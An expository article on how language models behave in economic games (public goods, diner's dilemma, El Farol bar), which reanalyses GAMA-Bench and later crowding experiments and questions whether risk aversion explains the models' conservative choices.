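# Cooperation and risk-averse play by language models in public goods and coordination games

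## The games and what a selfish, a cooperative and a cautious player would do

Language models are computer programs, like the one behind ChatGPT, that learn to write from a very large body of text. Since about 2023, researchers have had these models play games that economists have long used with human volunteers. Each game is a short set of rules with payoffs. The researchers put the rules in a prompt, and the model answers with a move. If there is another round, they report the result and ask again. The interest is partly practical. Affonso (2026), in *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*, points out that people increasingly let models negotiate contracts and buy supplies for them, so the way a model treats its counterparts can cost or earn somebody money.

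The models often play differently from a player who cares only about its own payoff. Some give away tokens they could have kept, and some stay away from a bar that has plenty of room. Researchers have attributed such behaviour to cooperation, to caution from safety tuning (training meant to keep a model harmless), or to failure to understand the game. A single score rarely shows which explanation is right, so it helps to calculate beforehand what each kind of player would do.

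Two of the three games below are social dilemmas, in which each player gains by acting selfishly but all end up worse off if everyone does. The third is a coordination game, in which a player does best by matching, or by differing from, what the others choose. A Nash equilibrium is a set of choices in which no player can gain by changing only their own choice. A dominant choice pays a player more than the alternative whatever the others do. If every player has one, the equilibrium is for everyone to take it.

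*How Far Are We on the Decision-Making of LLMs* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2024) introduced GAMA-Bench, a set of eight games for testing language models. The numbers here are its defaults. Ten players choose at the same time in each of twenty rounds, and they know from the start how many rounds there will be.

### The public goods game

Each player has 20 tokens and decides in secret how many to put into a common pot. The experimenter doubles the pot and splits it equally among all ten players, whatever each of them put in. A player who gives *c* tokens, in a group that gives *C* tokens altogether, ends the round with

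20 − *c* + 0.2*C*.

The 0.2 is the marginal per capita return, which is what a contributor gets back from each token. It equals the multiplier, 2, divided by the number of players, 10. A player who contributes a token gives up 1 and gets back 0.2, losing 0.8 however much the other nine give. Giving nothing is therefore the dominant choice, and the only equilibrium of a single round is that nobody gives.

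The group, however, gains from every contribution, since each token in the pot becomes two. If all ten players give everything, the pot holds 200 tokens, which double to 400, and each player gets 40. If nobody gives, each keeps 20. A lone free-rider (someone who takes a share of what others contribute while contributing little or nothing) does best, ending with 56 tokens while the nine full givers end with 36 each. A lone giver among nine free-riders ends with 4 tokens, and the free-riders end with 24 each.

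Because the game lasts twenty rounds, a selfish player might give early on in the hope that others follow. Backward induction rules this out if every player is selfish and knows that the others are too. Nobody has a reason to give in the last round, because there is no later round in which others could return the favour. Giving in round 19 therefore can't encourage anyone to give in round 20, and the same reasoning applies to each earlier round. But a selfish player who suspects that some of the others will answer generosity with generosity can have a reason to give for a while, although the others would together have to add four tokens in response to make up for the 0.8 lost on one token. Giving in the final round is therefore better evidence of unselfishness than giving in the first.

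### The diner's dilemma

Ten diners agree to split the bill equally, and each then orders either an expensive dish or a cheap one. The expensive dish costs 20 and is worth 20 to the person who eats it. The cheap dish costs 10 and is worth 15. Someone eating alone would order the cheap dish, gaining 5 instead of 0.

When ten diners split the bill, one who switches from the cheap dish to the costly one adds 10 to the bill but pays only 1 of that. The costly dish is worth 5 more to the diner, so the switch gains them 4. This gain doesn't depend on what the others order. If *k* of them order the costly dish, a diner ends with 5 − *k* by ordering the cheap dish and 9 − *k* by ordering the costly one. The costly dish is therefore dominant, but if everyone orders it, each diner ends with 0 instead of the 5 they would have had if everyone had ordered the cheap dish. Glance and Huberman described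 this sort of trap in *The Dynamics of Social Dilemmas*, a 1994 Scientific American article on how cooperation arises in groups and why it can suddenly change.

The diner's dilemma presents the same trade-off as the public goods game. A diner who orders the cheap dish gives up 4 and saves the other nine 1 each, or 9 in all. A player who gives a token loses 0.8, and the other nine receive 1.8 between them. In both games, the others gain 2.25 for every unit the player gives up. Suppose a player values a unit for someone else at a fixed fraction of a unit for itself. If that fraction is above 4/9, the player gives all its tokens and orders the cheap dish; if it is below 4/9, the player keeps its tokens and orders the costly dish. Only a player whose fraction is exactly 4/9 might keep its tokens and order the cheap dish, because it is indifferent between the options in both games.

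However, the wording is less neutral in the diner's dilemma than in the public goods game. In the public goods prompt, Huang and colleagues set the goal of holding as many tokens as possible at the end. In the diner's dilemma, the goal is to maximise "overall satisfaction", balancing the quality of the dish against the shared cost, which a reader could take as a nudge towards moderation.

### The bar

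The El Farol bar game is named after a bar in Santa Fe. In *Inductive Reasoning and Bounded Rationality*, Arthur (1994) imagined 100 people who each decide every week, without talking to one another, whether to go to the bar. The evening is enjoyable only if fewer than 60 turn up. Arthur argued that any forecast everyone shares will be wrong, because they will all go if they expect few people and all stay home if they expect most to go.

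In GAMA-Bench's version of the game, a player who stays home always gets 5, while a player who goes to the bar gets 10 if it is not overcrowded and 0 if it is. The bar is overcrowded when more than 60% of the players go, which means seven or more of the ten. Neither choice is dominant, because a player does better by going if five or fewer of the others go and by staying home if six or more do.

If six players go to the bar and four stay home, nobody gains by changing their choice alone. Each of the six gets 10 and would drop to 5 by staying home, and each of the four gets 5 and would drop to 0 by going, since they would be the seventh. This is therefore an equilibrium, and there are 210 ways to choose the six. No other attendance is an equilibrium, because with fewer than six in the bar somebody at home would gain by going, and with more than six somebody in the bar would gain by staying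 home. The game has no equilibrium in which all ten players make the *same* definite choice, but Huang and colleagues are mistaken when they write that it has no equilibrium in definite choices at all. Farago, Greenwald and Hall, in *Fair and Efficient Solutions to the Santa Fe Bar Problem*, give the general result that every equilibrium in definite choices fills the bar exactly to capacity.

A six-four split also gives the group its highest possible total, 80 units, or an average of 8 per player. But it is unfair, and ten players who cannot talk have no obvious way to decide who stays home. The fair alternative is a mixed strategy, in which each player chooses at random with fixed probabilities. Suppose all ten go with the same probability *p*. A player who goes finds room if at most five of the other nine also go. The expected payoff from going is 10 multiplied by the chance of finding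 room, against 5 for staying home, so a player is willing to randomise only if that chance is one half. Solving for *p* gives 0.607, or about 61% attendance, close to the 60% given by Huang and colleagues.

This equilibrium is fair but wasteful. Here is what happens to the ten players at various shared rates of attendance.

| Probability with which each player goes | Chance that a player who goes finds room | Average payoff per player |
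|---|---|---|
| 0% | 100% | 5.0 |
| 25% | 99% | 6.2 |
| 40% | 90% | 6.6 |
| 52% | 71% | 6.1 |
| 61% (equilibrium) | 50% | 5.0 |
| 100% | 0% | 0.0 |

At the equilibrium, players earn on average what they would have earned if they had all stayed home every night, because each must be indifferent between going to the bar and staying home. They would do better as a group by going less often, about 40% of the time. Farago and colleagues found the same pattern with 100 players and room for 60, counting a good evening as +1, a crowded one as −1 and staying home as 0. The total payoff was close to zero when everyone went with probability 0.6, and the best of the rates they tried was 0.5, with a total of 47.8. So a group whose attendance falls well short of 60% may be cautious, but it may also be doing what is best for players who cannot coordinate.

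Can players who learn from experience reach one of these equilibria? Kets, in *The Costs of Miscoordination*, notes that classical game theory assumes players will settle on some equilibrium without explaining how they get there, and that any stable pattern in the bar has to involve people who keep behaving differently from one another. Arthur's simulation produced a version of this. He gave each simulated person several rules of thumb for forecasting attendance, such as the same as last week or the average of the last four weeks, and had them act on whichever had lately been most accurate. Attendance varied from week to week but averaged 60. Farago and colleagues tried other learning rules. When each simulated player tracked how often the bar was uncrowded on the nights they went, attendance settled at exactly 60, and every player ended up either always going or never going. When players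 instead shifted gradually towards whatever had worked well for them, attendance hovered around 60 and they kept randomising. Whitehead, in *The El Farol Bar Problem Revisited*, concludes from a model of reinforcement learning that a population should sort itself into people who always go and people who almost never do.

Sorting into players who go and players who stay is harder in self-play, where all the players are copies of the same model. Ten copies with identical prompts start out the same, so only chance, and the different histories it produces, can lead some to go and others to stay.

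### Where risk aversion can matter

Loosely, a risk-averse player prefers a sure payoff to a gamble with the same or a somewhat higher average payoff. To make this exact, economists use a utility function *u*, which converts a payoff into how much the player values it. A player is risk-averse if, for every gamble *X*,

*u*(E[*X*]) ≥ E[*u*(*X*)],

where E stands for the average over the possible outcomes. In words, the player likes receiving the average payoff for certain at least as much as taking the gamble. This holds when *u* is concave, meaning that each further unit of payoff adds no more value than the one before it. The square root is a common example. A player with *u*(*x*) = √*x* values a coin flip between 0 and 10 no more than a sure payoff of 2.5, half of the flip's average.

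In the bar game a player with utility function *u* goes if

*P* · *u*(10) + (1 − *P*) · *u*(0) > *u*(5),

where *P* is the chance of finding room. Someone who cares only about the average payoff needs *P* to be above 0.5. With the square root, the required chance rises to √5/√10, or about 0.71. That sounds like a large change, but its effect on attendance is modest. If all ten players have square-root utility, the equilibrium moves from 61% to about 52%. The reason is that players who stay home make room for the rest, and this draws some of them back. The cautious group even ends up richer, with an average payoff of 6.1 against 5.0.

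Stronger risk aversion lowers attendance further, but not to zero. In equilibrium, players who insisted on a 99% chance of finding room would still go a quarter of the time. If nobody else ever goes, a player who goes is certain to get 10, so there is no risk to avoid. Ten players who all stay home every night must therefore be mistaken about each other, however much they dislike risk. This mistake can last in one version of the game in GAMA-Bench, because players who stay home do not find out how full the bar was.

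Risk aversion does not affect what a player should choose in a single round of either social dilemma. Players don't know what the others will do, but whatever it is, a player is 0.8 better off keeping a token than giving it, and a diner is 4 better off with the costly dish. Anyone who prefers more to less will therefore take the dominant choice, whether or not their utility function is concave. Giving to the pot is a certain loss of 0.8 per token rather than a risky investment. Risk aversion can matter only in the repeated game, where giving early in the hope that others will follow is a gamble that a more risk-averse player would be slower to take.

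Theorists usually use another game, the stag hunt, to study the conflict between safety and cooperation. Two hunters choose separately whether to hunt a stag, which takes both of them to catch, or a hare, which either can catch alone. With the bar game's payoffs, each gets 10 if both hunt the stag, anyone who hunts a hare gets 5, and someone who hunts the stag alone gets 0. Both hunting the stag and both hunting hares are equilibria, but the first is better for both. A hunter who cares about the average payoff hunts the stag if the other is more than 50% likely to do so, while one with square-root utility needs about 71%. Caution can therefore keep the players from an outcome they would both prefer, and once both are hunting hares, neither gains by switching alone. In the bar game, by contrast, going is better the more the others stay home. In the two social dilemmas, the jointly best choice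 is never a selfish player's best reply, so such a player would not make it even if certain that the others would.

### Telling the players apart

The selfish player maximises its own payoff and expects the others to do the same. The cooperative player aims for the largest total payoff for the group. The conservative player picks the option with the sure payoff or the smaller outlay. "Conservative" describes only the behaviour, which could come from risk aversion, a habit picked up in training or a misreading of the rules.

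| Game | Selfish player | Cooperative player | Conservative player |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public goods | Gives nothing | Gives all 20 tokens | Gives nothing |
| Diner's dilemma | Orders the costly dish | Orders the cheap dish | Orders the cheap dish |
| Bar | Goes if at most five others seem likely to go; about 61% of the time if all ten randomise alike | Takes turns so that six go each night; about 40% of the time if the ten cannot sort themselves out | Stays home |

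Neither social dilemma is enough on its own to identify a conservative player. A model that keeps its tokens could be selfish or conservative, and a model that orders the cheap dish could be cooperative or conservative. Doing both suggests a conservative player, because someone who weighs the payoffs consistently should not make both choices, however much or little they care about others.

The conservative player orders the cheap dish, but that dish has the lower worst-case payoff. A diner who orders it gets −4 if the other nine order the costly dish, whereas the worst payoff from the costly dish is 0. A diner guarding against the worst case would therefore order the costly dish, as the selfish player does. If a model orders the cheap dish out of caution, it is being cautious about the price rather than the payoff, so "risk aversion" is a doubtful name for its behavior.

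A player who has not understood the game fits none of these types. Such a player might give about half its tokens or copy whatever did well last time, and could make the cooperative choice by luck. One way to test understanding is to change the numbers. When giving becomes more profitable or the bar gets bigger, a player who understands the game has a reason to respond if the change is large enough to matter to a player of its type.

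### What people do

Human players don't match the selfish column well either. In public goods experiments of this kind, people contribute 37.7% of their tokens on average, according to earlier research cited by Affonso. That would be between seven and eight of GAMA-Bench's 20 tokens per round. People also cooperate about 37% of the time in one-shot prisoner's dilemmas, the two-player version of the same conflict.

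Contributions vary widely around this average. *Linear Public Goods Experiments* (Zelmer, 2003) pooled 27 studies with 711 groups to find what affects them. People contribute more when the marginal per capita return is higher, when they can communicate, when they stay with the same group throughout, and when the experimenter describes the game in positive terms. Children contribute more than adults. Contributions are lower among experienced participants, in groups whose members start with unequal amounts, and when the experimenter first asks people what they expect the others to do. GAMA-Bench's return of 0.2 is low and its players cannot talk, so human groups might well give less than 38% under its rules, although they would keep the same partners for all twenty rounds, which tends to raise contributions.

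Contributions also fall as the game goes on. *The Inefficiency of Splitting the Bill*, by Gneezy, Haruvy and Yafe, reviews experiments in which this happened whether or not players' partners changed. Because of this decline, some economists suspect that part of the early generosity is confusion. The paper cites an experiment in which Andreoni removed the monetary reason to cooperate and found that cooperation dropped but did not vanish. He estimated that about 75% of subjects were cooperative, and that half of these were confused about the incentives while the other half understood free-riding and chose to be kind. The decline usually stops short of zero. Affonso reports that in prisoner's dilemmas with a known last round, cooperation in that round is typically between 10% and 20%. Economists were therefore asking whether generous players are kind or confused long before language models existed,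 and a model that gives steadily for twenty rounds behaves less like a person than its average contribution might suggest.

Gneezy and colleagues tested the diner's dilemma with real meals. They invited groups of six, mostly strangers, to a restaurant near the Technion, a university in Israel, and had them write down their orders without talking. Diners who paid for themselves ordered meals costing 37.3 shekels on average, those who split the bill ordered 50.9 shekels' worth, and those who ate for free ordered 82.3. People responded to the incentive much as the theory predicts. To test whether diners splitting the bill were still holding back to spare the others, the researchers had another twelve people pay one sixth of their own meal and covered the rest themselves. These diners paid the same share of their own order as under the split bill, but their order didn't add to anyone else's bill.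 They ordered 57.4 shekels' worth, somewhat more than the 50.9, but with so few people the difference could easily be chance. The researchers had also asked some of the groups in advance how they would like to pay, and 80% of those diners chose to pay separately.

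## GPT-4 against copies of itself in GAMA-Bench

The view that language models play these games conservatively goes back to GAMA-Bench. Huang and colleagues posted the first version of the paper in March 2024, with results for five models. *Competing Large Language Models in Multi-Agent Gaming Environments* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2025), a longer version published at the machine-learning conference ICLR, covers thirteen. All thirteen date from 2023 and 2024, and their makers have long since replaced them, so the results are not a guide to how current models play. They are still worth examining in detail because the paper contains enough data to check the explanation it gives.

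### The set-up

Every result below comes from self-play, with ten copies of one model in each game. Huang and colleagues ran each twenty-round game five times at a temperature of 1. Temperature controls how much randomness goes into a model's answers, and at 0 a model nearly always gives its most likely answer. After each round, the researchers gave each player its result and asked for its next move in a fixed format with room only for the choice. GPT-4 wrote the prompts from published descriptions of the games, and the researchers checked them by hand.

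Each request restated the player's goal. In the public goods game, the goal was to "maximize your total token count by the end of the game". In the bar game, it was to "maximize your fun", followed by advice to go if the player predicted that fewer than 60% would go and to stay home otherwise. This advice is slightly more cautious than the rules, under which the bar is still fun when exactly 60% of the players go.

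The diner's dilemma had a vaguer goal, to "maximize your overall satisfaction, balancing the quality of the dish and the cost shared". Whether choosing the cheap dish is a mistake depends on how a player reads that line. The rules give each dish a price and a "utility" and explain that everyone splits the bill, but they don't state that a player's result is the utility of its dish minus its share of the bill. A player who works this out will find that choosing the cheap dish lowers its result by 4 every round. But "balancing" the "cost shared" could also mean keeping the whole table's bill down, in which case the cheap dish is what the researchers asked for. The rules also mention that the costly dish is not worth its price to someone dining alone, which is true but irrelevant at a table of ten.

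### What the models did

GAMA-Bench scores each game out of 100. In the published version, the public goods score is the percentage of tokens that players kept, and the diner's dilemma score is the percentage of orders for the costly dish. GPT-4 Turbo, a version of GPT-4 from January 2024, scored 89.2 in the public goods game and 0.9 in the diner's dilemma. It therefore gave away 10.8% of its tokens, or about 2 out of 20 each round, and ordered the cheap dish 99.1% of the time.

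The bar score depends on how far attendance was from 60%. If *d* is the average gap between 0.6 and the share of players who went, the score is

100 × (0.6 − *d*) / 0.6.

GPT-4 Turbo scored 23.0, which makes *d* equal to 0.462. If the bar was never overcrowded, average attendance was 0.6 − 0.462 = 0.138, or about 14%, which means one or two of the ten copies went on a typical night.

The 14% figure is a minimum, because the formula gives the same score to attendance equally far above or below 60%. Ten copies that all went on fourteen nights and all stayed home on the other six would also have scored about 23. But Huang and colleagues describe GPT-4's strategy as "favoring staying at home", so the true figure is probably not far above 14%.

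Here are the same conversions for six of the thirteen models. The ± figures are standard deviations over the five runs.

| Model | Tokens given | Orders for the cheap dish | Bar score | Lowest attendance that fits the score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 (January 2024 version) | 61% | 97% | 68.7 ± 2.7 | 41% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 11% | 99% | 23.0 ± 8.0 | 14% |
| GPT-4o | 9% | 89% | 70.0 ± 22.1 | 42% |
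| Gemini-1.5-Pro | 0% | 64% | 37.2 ± 4.2 | 22% |
| LLaMA-3.1-405B | 3% | 86% | 20.5 ± 24.2 | 12% |
| Qwen-2-72B | 19% | 100% | 17.0 ± 25.5 | 10% |

For comparison, ten players who each went to the bar with probability 0.6, independently of one another, would score about 80 on average.

GPT-4 Turbo's combination of choices was common. Five of the six models in the table, as well as the older Gemini-1.0-Pro, kept most of their tokens and usually ordered the cheap dish. A player who weighs the payoffs consistently would not do both.

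The bar averages for LLaMA-3.1-405B and Qwen-2 are hard to interpret because their standard deviations are larger than the averages. Qwen-2's five scores average 17.0 with a standard deviation of 25.5. Since scores can't go below zero, at least one must be about 48 or higher, and the other four must average below 10. This means that hardly any Qwen-2 players went to the bar in most runs and many went in at least one, rather than players steadily going 10% of the time.

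GPT-4o scored higher but varied just as much, with scores of 95.0, 41.7, 70.8, 55.0 and 87.5 across its five runs. A score of 95.0 means that exactly six copies went on at least fourteen of the twenty nights, far more often than independent random choices would produce. Most likely, some copies in that run always went and some always stayed home. In the run that scored 41.7, which used the same model, prompt and settings, attendance may have been as low as 25%.

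### The explanation, and how it changed

Huang and colleagues attribute GPT-4's low scores in the bar game and the diner's dilemma to "conservative strategies favoring staying at home and spending less money". They explain its high score in the public goods game similarly, saying that GPT-4 has a "risk-averse preference" and so "does not take the risk to invest". They also blame LLaMA-3.1-405B's poor result in the bar game on an overly conservative strategy, and note that the smaller LLaMA-3.1-70B did better.

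In the 2024 version, Huang and colleagues already called GPT-4's play in the bar game conservative, but they attributed its low contributions to "a preference for individual gain over collective benefit". The contributions are the same in both versions, 10.8% of the tokens, but the scoring changed from rewarding giving to rewarding keeping. They interpreted the same choices first as selfishness and later as risk aversion, and no new data on GPT-4 Turbo prompted the change.

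No version of the paper identifies safety training as the cause. An appendix to the published version comes closest, attributing "risk-averse tuning" to GPT-4o after an attempt to bypass the model's alignment training. That attempt barely changed the model's choices, and the slight shift was in the opposite direction to the one the appendix concludes. Citing GAMA-Bench as evidence that safety tuning makes models timid therefore goes well beyond what the experiment tested.

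### Does risk aversion fit the choices?

"Conservative" accurately describes GPT-4 Turbo's behaviour, since the model took the option with the sure payoff or the smaller outlay in all three games. Risk aversion is much less convincing as an explanation for these choices.

Risk aversion cannot explain why GPT-4 chose the cheap dish in the diner's dilemma, because the costly dish gives a player a higher payoff whatever the others order. The copies chose the cheap dish in 99% of their orders, so a copy that switched would nearly always have ended the round with about 9 instead of 5.

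In the public goods game, both selfish and conservative players keep their tokens, so the result isn't evidence for one explanation over the other. Huang and colleagues quote GPT-4o reasoning in this game that "If no contribution is made to the public pot, I will have no loss." This sounds like worry about losses, but it is also a correct reason for making the dominant choice.

Huang and colleagues also see caution in a fourth game, a sealed-bid auction. Each player privately learns what an item is worth to it, the highest bidder wins, and the winner pays its own bid. GPT-4 Turbo bid on average 24.2% below its valuations, which Huang and colleagues attribute to a strategy of not risking high or low bids. But risk aversion should push bids up in this kind of auction, because a low bid gambles on a larger profit with a smaller chance of winning.

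The researchers drew valuations at random from 0 to 200. If the other nine players all bid 90% of their valuations, a player who cares only about its average profit maximises (*v* − *b*) × *b*⁹, where *v* is its valuation and *b* its bid, so its best bid is also 90% of *v*. A risk-averse player would bid more. GPT-4 Turbo bid about 76% on average. This doesn't prove that GPT-4 Turbo likes risk, because the players did not know how the valuations were drawn, and a few very low bids for nearly worthless items could distort the average. Still, bids below 90% don't support the explanation that it was avoiding risk.

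The bar game is the only one of the three main games where risk aversion can affect a single round, but the numbers are too extreme for ordinary risk aversion to explain. Suppose each copy went to the bar with probability 0.138, independently of the others. A copy that went would find it overcrowded only if at least six of the other nine also went, which has a chance of about 1 in 2,500. A player who knew this and still preferred to stay home would have to prefer a sure 5 to a 99.9% chance of 10. A player with square-root utility, for example, would take the gamble if the chance of getting 10 were above about 71%.

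### An empty bar that nobody sees

The copies may not have known that the bar was nearly empty. Huang and colleagues wrote two versions of the game but scored only the "implicit" one, "for simplicity". In the "explicit" version, every player learns after each round how many went. In the implicit version, players who went can tell from their payoff whether the bar was overcrowded, but players who stayed home learn only that they gained 5, which they get whether there were nine people in the bar or none.

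A player that expects the bar to be crowded stays home, so it doesn't find out whether the bar was crowded. It can therefore keep that expectation for all twenty rounds, even if it is wrong every night.

Copies of GPT-3.5 tended to go to the bar on the first night, found it overcrowded and then mostly stayed home. When they couldn't see the attendance, they took from roughly the second round to the sixth to discover that there was room again, and average attendance afterwards was lower than in the explicit version, which showed them the attendance.

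A player who thought ahead would try to get out of the trap. Suppose it believes the bar is either roomy every night or crowded every night, and nineteen nights remain. A trial visit loses the player 5 if the bar is crowded, but lets it gain an extra 5 on each of the nineteen nights if the bar is roomy. The visit raises the player's expected total if the chance of a roomy bar is above 1 in 20. A player with square-root utility needs a chance of about 11%, so moderate risk aversion gives little reason to stay in the trap. In self-play, however, ten copies that reason alike may all make their trial visit on the same night and crowd the bar.

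LLaMA-3.1-70B may have done something like this. Its bar score was 64.2 at temperature 1 but 6.7 at temperature 0, where copies with the same history tend to make the same choice. Ten copies would score 6.7 if they all went on four nights and all stayed home on the other sixteen. They would get the same score from eight visits in total, scattered over the twenty nights, so this is only a possibility.

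The trap could also explain why the runs differ so much, even if caution plays no part. Suppose each copy repeats its last choice unless it turned out badly. Those who went and found room go again, and those who stayed home and got their 5 stay home again. Attendance then stays at whatever it was on the first uncrowded night. If six copies went that night, the group would score 100 and look well coordinated. If only one went, the group would score about 17 and look very cautious, even though the copies' attitude to risk would be the same in both cases.

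This rule would produce the kind of spread that GPT-4o and Qwen-2 had, though nobody has shown that either model followed it. Huang and colleagues do report that GPT-3.5 based its decisions mainly on the previous round's outcome rather than working out the best strategy. The obvious test is to run GPT-4 Turbo in the explicit version. If its copies saw an almost empty bar every night and still stayed home, that would rule out both the information trap and any reasonable amount of risk aversion.

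### Thrift, cooperation or misreading

If risk aversion doesn't explain the pattern, one possible explanation is thrift, a habit of choosing whatever involves spending less. The paper's phrase "spending less money" is closer to thrift than to risk aversion. Thrift fits the two social dilemmas, where GPT-4 Turbo kept its tokens and ordered the dish labelled "cheap" rather than the one labelled "costly". It doesn't explain the bar game, where the prompt puts no price on going.

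Cooperation can explain why GPT-4 Turbo ordered the cheap dish, but not its other choices. A player generous enough to order that dish would also give all its tokens to the pot, and GPT-4 Turbo gave about a tenth. Its attendance at the bar was also far below the roughly 40% that would be best for the group.

GPT-3.5 looks much more cooperative. It gave 61% of its tokens and ordered the cheap dish 97% of the time. Its contributions rose over the game, whereas people's usually fall. When the researchers replaced one of the ten players with a free-rider that gave nothing, the other nine gave more. Huang and colleagues at first describe this model as putting the collective benefit ahead of its own interest.

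But they also changed the numbers in the games, and those results point to a model that had not understood the rules. In the public goods game they varied the multiplier, which is normally 2:

| Multiplier | GPT-3.5 gave | LLaMA-3.1-70B gave | Gemini-1.5-Pro gave |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 58% | 5% | 0% |
| 0.5 | 71% | 5% | 0% |
| 1 | 48% | 5% | 0% |
| 2 | 59% | 7% | 0% |
| 4 | 74% | 17% | 0% |

With a multiplier of 0, every token in the pot disappears. Contributing helps nobody, so it can't be kindness, yet GPT-3.5 still gave more than half of its tokens. The GAMA-Bench paper concludes that the model did not understand the rules. LLaMA-3.1-70B gave almost nothing when contributions destroyed tokens or only redistributed them, and gave more when contributions helped the group substantially. A mildly cooperative player who understood the game would behave this way, but the evidence is thin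 because each figure seems to come from a single run.

GPT-3.5 did no better in the bar game. It went to the bar 47% of the time when the capacity was 0%, although anyone who goes is then certain to get 0. When the capacity was 100%, it stayed home 40% of the time, although the bar can never be overcrowded and going guarantees 10. It went about half the time whatever the capacity, and Huang and colleagues conclude that it was acting at random.

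The stronger models responded to the capacity, but not completely. When the capacity was 100% and crowding was impossible, Gemini-1.5-Pro still stayed home about a third of the time and LLaMA-3.1-70B 28% of the time. Risk aversion can't explain this, because going carried no risk. The advice in the prompt may be part of the reason. Taken literally, it tells a player to go only if it predicts that fewer than 100% of players will go, so a model that followed it and ignored the payoffs could decide to stay home. Whatever the reason, it could also account for some of the apparent caution in the ordinary version of the game.

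Three of the weaker models showed the opposite inconsistency to GPT-4 Turbo's, acting generously when giving tokens but selfishly when ordering dishes. The oldest GPT-3.5, from June 2023, gave 82% of its tokens but ordered the costly dish 67% of the time. LLaMA-3.1-8B and Mixtral-8x7B, a small model from Mistral, also gave most of their tokens and ordered the costly dish in most rounds. These models seem more likely to have responded to the wording of each game separately than to have a special temperament, which nobody has proposed for them. GPT-4 Turbo may also have responded to each game's wording separately.

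The wording of the prompts certainly affected GPT-3.5's play. Huang and colleagues had GPT-4 reword each prompt in four ways without changing the numbers. Depending on the wording, GPT-3.5 ordered the cheap dish between 43% and 100% of the time, compared with 94% to 100% across five runs of the original prompt. Its contributions to the pot ranged from 50% to 76%, but they had varied nearly as much between runs of the original. Some of the rewording may have accidentally changed the rules. The paper prints the new prompts for only one game, in which players try to guess two thirds of the average number chosen. In one of these prompts, GPT-4 wrote that the *median* of the numbers matters and then referred to the average again.

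Adding the sentence "Let's think step by step" had an even larger effect. GPT-3.5's orders for the cheap dish fell from 96% to 18%, and its contributions fell from 59% to 44%. In the 2024 version, Huang and colleagues give 69% as the starting point for the cheap dish, so that fall may be smaller, though still large. GPT-3.5's score in the bar game hardly changed. The drop in cheap orders suggests that they were a mistake, because a settled preference for thrift or for helping the table should not vanish when a model works through the payoffs.

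The researchers also gave GPT-3.5 roles to play. It always ordered the cheap dish as a "cooperative and collaborative" assistant, but only 53% of the time as a mathematician. As a "selfish and greedy" assistant, it ordered the cheap dish 83% of the time and gave away 63% of its tokens, slightly more than it gave without a role. GPT-3.5 probably didn't account for what it lost by giving, since it gave away most of its tokens even when told to be greedy.

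These results bear on GPT-4 Turbo only indirectly. The researchers tried the step-by-step sentence and the roles only on GPT-3.5. They repeated the tests of wording, temperature and game settings on LLaMA-3.1-70B, Gemini-1.5-Pro and GPT-4o, but not on GPT-4 Turbo, whose play led them to speak of risk aversion. GPT-4o is the most closely related model they did test. Across the five wordings, it never gave more than 11% of its tokens, so its tendency to keep them looks stable. Its preference for the cheap dish looks less stable. It ordered that dish 77% to 97% of the time in five runs with the original prompt, but only 50% to 67% of the time with the four rewritten ones. Across different temperatures, the figure ranged from 36% to 92% with no clear trend. GPT-4o may well have understood the public goods game and played it selfishly, while its choice of dish depended on details that should not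 matter to a cautious or cooperative player.

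## Whether to go to the bar: crowding experiments with newer models

In GAMA-Bench, copies of GPT-4 Turbo left the bar almost empty. Later experiments with other models mostly found higher attendance. In one, the players overcrowded the bar in more than half of the rounds, and in another, attendance settled slightly above capacity. In a third, the players stayed home until the researchers changed the capacity and rewrote the prompt. These experiments also changed the payoff for staying home and what players know about each other, so the higher attendance isn't good evidence that newer models are less risk-averse.

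### Three or four agents and a limited supply

*Three AI-agents walk into a bar* (Mori and Johnson, 2026) uses the bar as a stand-in for any shared supply, such as electricity or computing power. In each round, three or four agents separately decide whether to request one unit, the equivalent of going to the bar. The supply can meet only one or two requests, and more than that overload it. The study covers 43 experiments of 30 to 100 rounds each, with 154 agents in total.

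The smaller models were Gemini 2.5 Flash, GPT-3.5 and Claude 3 Haiku, and the larger ones were Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4 Turbo and Claude Sonnet 4.5. Some of these models are not new, including GPT-4 Turbo, whose version here dates from April 2024, three months after the one that chose to stay home in GAMA-Bench.

Each agent knew the number of players and the capacity. It saw the attendance in the last five to ten rounds, even for rounds when it had stayed home, along with its own results. It could not talk to the others and did not know that they were language models. The researchers gave many of the agents a personality, such as cautious, optimistic or contrarian.

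An agent gained 1 point if it went when there was room or stayed home when the supply was overloaded, and otherwise lost 1 point. Staying home was therefore risky, unlike in GAMA-Bench, where it is a safe option. These payoffs also prevent the experiment from detecting risk aversion in a single round. When the only possible payoffs are +1 and −1, any agent that prefers +1 should pick the option more likely to win, whatever its attitude to risk.

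Mori and Johnson compare the agents with players who go at random, each with a probability equal to the capacity divided by the number of players. With four players and room for two, each random player has a 50% chance of going, and together they overload the supply in 31.25% of rounds. The smaller models overloaded it in 53.8% of rounds and the larger models in 72.5%. Mori and Johnson conclude that more capable agents make the system less safe.

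A coin flip is a sensible standard for an engineer who wants to keep demand within capacity. But the prompt told the agents to maximise their own payoff, and a selfish player facing three coin-flippers should always go. Going wins if at most one of the other three goes, which happens half the time. Staying home wins only if all three go, which happens one time in eight. (If exactly two go, the player loses either way.) If all four players are selfish and go with the same probability, in equilibrium each goes about 65% of the time and the supply is overloaded in about 57% of rounds. The smaller models came close to this, so their overloads aren't a sign that they misunderstood the game, though they are still a problem for the engineer.

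The larger models' 72.5% is above that level, but the evidence that capability caused the difference is weak. Mori and Johnson acknowledge that the runs also differed in personalities and in how the researchers added randomness. The paper gives no margin of error for either figure.

The figures are also hard to reconcile with one another. With four players and room for two, an overload means that at least three went, so if 72.5% of rounds were overloaded, the average agent must have taken part in an overload in at least 54% of rounds. But the paper also describes a set of four-player runs with large models in which 19 of the 20 agents belonged to a type that took part in overloads in only about 21% of rounds on average. Even allowing for variation within that type, these cannot be the runs that produced the 72.5% unless one of the numbers is wrong.

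### Aggressive, conservative and opportunistic agents

To look for patterns in individual agents' behavior, Mori and Johnson measured six things about each agent, including how often it went to the bar and how often it found room. They then sorted the agents into three groups by applying k-means clustering to five of these measures. This method groups similar cases together, and the researcher chooses the number of groups.

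| Type | Share of agents | How often they went | Visits that found room | Average longest streak without a successful visit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opportunistic | 48.1% | 85% | 13% | 35 rounds |
| Aggressive | 27.3% | 59% | 62% | 11 rounds |
| Conservative | 24.7% | 20% | 10% | 74 rounds |

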